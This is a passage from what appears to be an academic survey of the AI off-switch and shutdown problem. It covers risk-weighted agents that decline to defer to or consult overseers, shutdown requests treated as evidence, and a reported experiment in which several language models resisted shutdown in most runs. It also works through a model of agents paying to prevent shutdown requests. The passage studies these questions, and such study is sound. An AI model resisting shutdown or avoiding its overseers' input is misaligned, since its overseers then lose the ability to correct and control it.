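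In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the human send the robot examples of their preferences, which the robot uses to estimate what the human values. They confirm that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's values, and find that the human has no incentive to lie in these messages. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives both the human and the AI system private information. Giving either of them more information can then make the system defer more or less, even when both act optimally.

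### Whether cautious agents refuse to ask

The robot in the off-switch game maximizes expected utility. Neth argues that the guarantee that it will defer to the human may fail for agents that follow other rules, since deferring is a way of learning and such agents do not always prefer to learn. His examples include risk-weighted agents and agents that represent uncertainty with sets of probabilities.

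When the human never errs, this objection does not apply. Deferring then gives the value of the action if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In every case, this is at least as good as either acting at once or switching off. A risk-weighted agent therefore defers too, as does an agent that uses maxmin expected utility or minimizes regret. A plain maximin agent may be indifferent between deferring and switching itself off, because both have a worst case of 0.

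Humans make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes not offer people an off switch, as in their example of a driverless car with a toddler on board. For example, an action might be worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and the human might give the wrong answer with probability e whether the action is good or bad. If the robot must obey the answer, deferring is worth 9 − 10e to an expected utility maximizer. Acting at once is worth 8, so this robot defers as long as the human errs no more than 10% of the time.

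For a risk-weighted robot with r(x) = x², acting at once is worth 6.2 and deferring is worth

8.1 − 18.2e + 8.2e²,

which is the larger figure until e reaches about 11%. Caution makes this robot slightly more willing to defer. The comparison changes with the odds that the action is good:

| Chance that the action is good | Expected utility: defers up to an error rate of | Above that rate | Risk-weighted: defers up to an error rate of | Above that rate |
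|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | acts | 1% | acts |
| 90% | 10% | acts | 11% | acts |
| 70% | 30% | acts | 36% | switches off |
| 60% | 40% | acts | 26% | switches off |

The cautious robot defers less readily only in the last row, and there its alternative is to switch itself off.

The table also illustrates Neth's second objection, which applies to expected utility maximizers too. A robot that is 99% sure it is right stops deferring once the human errs more than 1% of the time. In the hotel example with the range of −10 to 90, Rob books without asking if the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. Such answers might come from a noisy channel, or from people who deceive others or themselves about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped that uncertainty would spare designers from specifying the right goal. Neth replies that designers would instead have to give the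 robot the right initial beliefs about human preferences, which is probably just as hard.

So far, the robot has had to obey the answer. Neth points out that deferring differs from learning because a robot that defers cannot act after hearing "no". If Rob maximized expected utility and were free to act anyway, it would always be willing to ask. At worst, it would listen to Alice and ignore her, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

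A sophisticated risk-weighted robot can mind asking even when it is free to ignore the answer. Take the action that is good with probability 0.9 again:

| How often the human errs | Acting at once | Asking, then choosing | What the robot would do after a "no" | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.20 | 7.21 | stop | yes |
| 15% | 6.20 | 5.55 | stop | no |
| 25% | 6.20 | 6.20 | act anyway | no preference |

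At an error rate of 15%, a "no" would lower the robot's confidence that the action is good from 90% to 61%, and the robot would stop because acting would be too risky. But looking ahead, it thinks it would stop too often when the action was good, so it prefers not to hear the answer. This happens at every error rate between about 11% and 21%, so Neth's first objection is correct for these agents, but only in that range. An expected utility maximizer has no such range, because asking loses its value at the same error rate at which the maximizer would start to ignore a "no".

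These agents may refuse information even when it is completely accurate, as the ticket example shows. Buchak's earlier paper, *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), traces such refusals to the risk of misleading evidence, meaning evidence that gives the agent good reason to choose something that turns out worse than what it would otherwise have chosen. In the example, an agent that learns the ticket is between 1 and 11 chooses the risky option, and it gets nothing if the ticket is 1. For an expected utility maximizer, the chance of a better choice always makes up for this risk, but for a cautious agent it may not.

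Suppose a human overseer knows whether the ticket is between 1 and 11 and always answers truthfully. The sophisticated agent still won't ask. In the off-switch game, the human's answer determines which choice is better, whereas here it only changes the odds. The same is true of many questions an agent might ask its overseers, such as whether a piece of equipment has failed before.

Campbell-Moore and Salow note that these refusals depend on sophisticated choice. A resolute agent can decide in advance to ignore any answer it would rather not act on, so free information never makes it worse off. It is therefore willing to listen, but its overseers can't be sure it will do what they say.

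Even expected utility maximizers may refuse to ask a human if they doubt their own reasoning. The proof that free information is never harmful assumes the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that no realistic agent should be certain of this, partly because exact updating can require an infeasible amount of computation. If there is any chance of a faulty update, there is some situation in which the agent does better by not asking.

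### A shutdown request as evidence

Thorstad extends Thornley's model so that a human may also request a shutdown without being consulted. The agent updates its beliefs before choosing between Prevent, Leave and Cause. The First Theorem still holds, but it now applies to the agent's preference after the request. Because a request is evidence of danger, Thorstad expects it to make many agents seek shutdown, even if they do not care about manipulation as such.

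How much evidence this takes depends on the agent's attitude to risk. With the test lottery's outcomes, an expected utility maximizer prefers shutdown once the chance of the bad outcome passes 50%. An agent with r(x) = x² prefers shutdown once that chance passes about 29%, and it also switches from Prevent to Cause at that point in the first test state. In the second test state, where only Cause makes the result certain, it switches at about 18%.

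In the test lottery, the chance of the bad outcome starts at 20%. An expected utility maximizer would seek shutdown if a request raised that chance to 50%, which would require people to be four times as likely to make the request when carrying on would end badly as when it would go well. The risk-weighted agent would seek shutdown at 29%, which would require them to be only about 1.7 times as likely. A worse outcome lowers both thresholds. If the bad result were −1,000, they would be about 1% and 0.5% respectively. This supports Thorstad's view that warnings about catastrophe could have a large effect on agents that regard the catastrophe as bad.

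The argument is much weaker for fact-finding agents that give no weight to the harm their overseers fear. For such an agent, a request only makes a button press look more likely, which increases what the agent can gain by choosing Prevent. A request might even be evidence that the agent's plans are about to succeed, if people tend to object at that point. Thorstad grants that his opponents could assume agents of this kind, but insists that they would have to defend the assumption.

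He also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models were told, partway through a set of maths problems, that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models and eliminated the resistance by explaining how to comply, and also by giving the reason for the shutdown. The stated reason was that a more capable system would replace the model, so the result shows that clear requests help but does not test whether models treat a request as evidence of danger.

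An agent that would comply with a shutdown request may still prefer not to receive one. Suppose the overseers misjudge the test lottery 30% of the time, sometimes requesting a shutdown when carrying on would go well and sometimes staying silent when it would go badly. A sophisticated agent with r(x) = x² would shut down after a request, because the chance of the bad outcome would have risen to 37%. Before any request, however, it values carrying on without hearing from the overseers at 2.8 and listening to them at only 1.97. It would therefore give up as much as 0.83 to prevent requests. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem requires agents not to do this when their actions would lead to catastrophe. The incentive exists at error rates between about 24% and 38%, so more accurate overseers would remove it.
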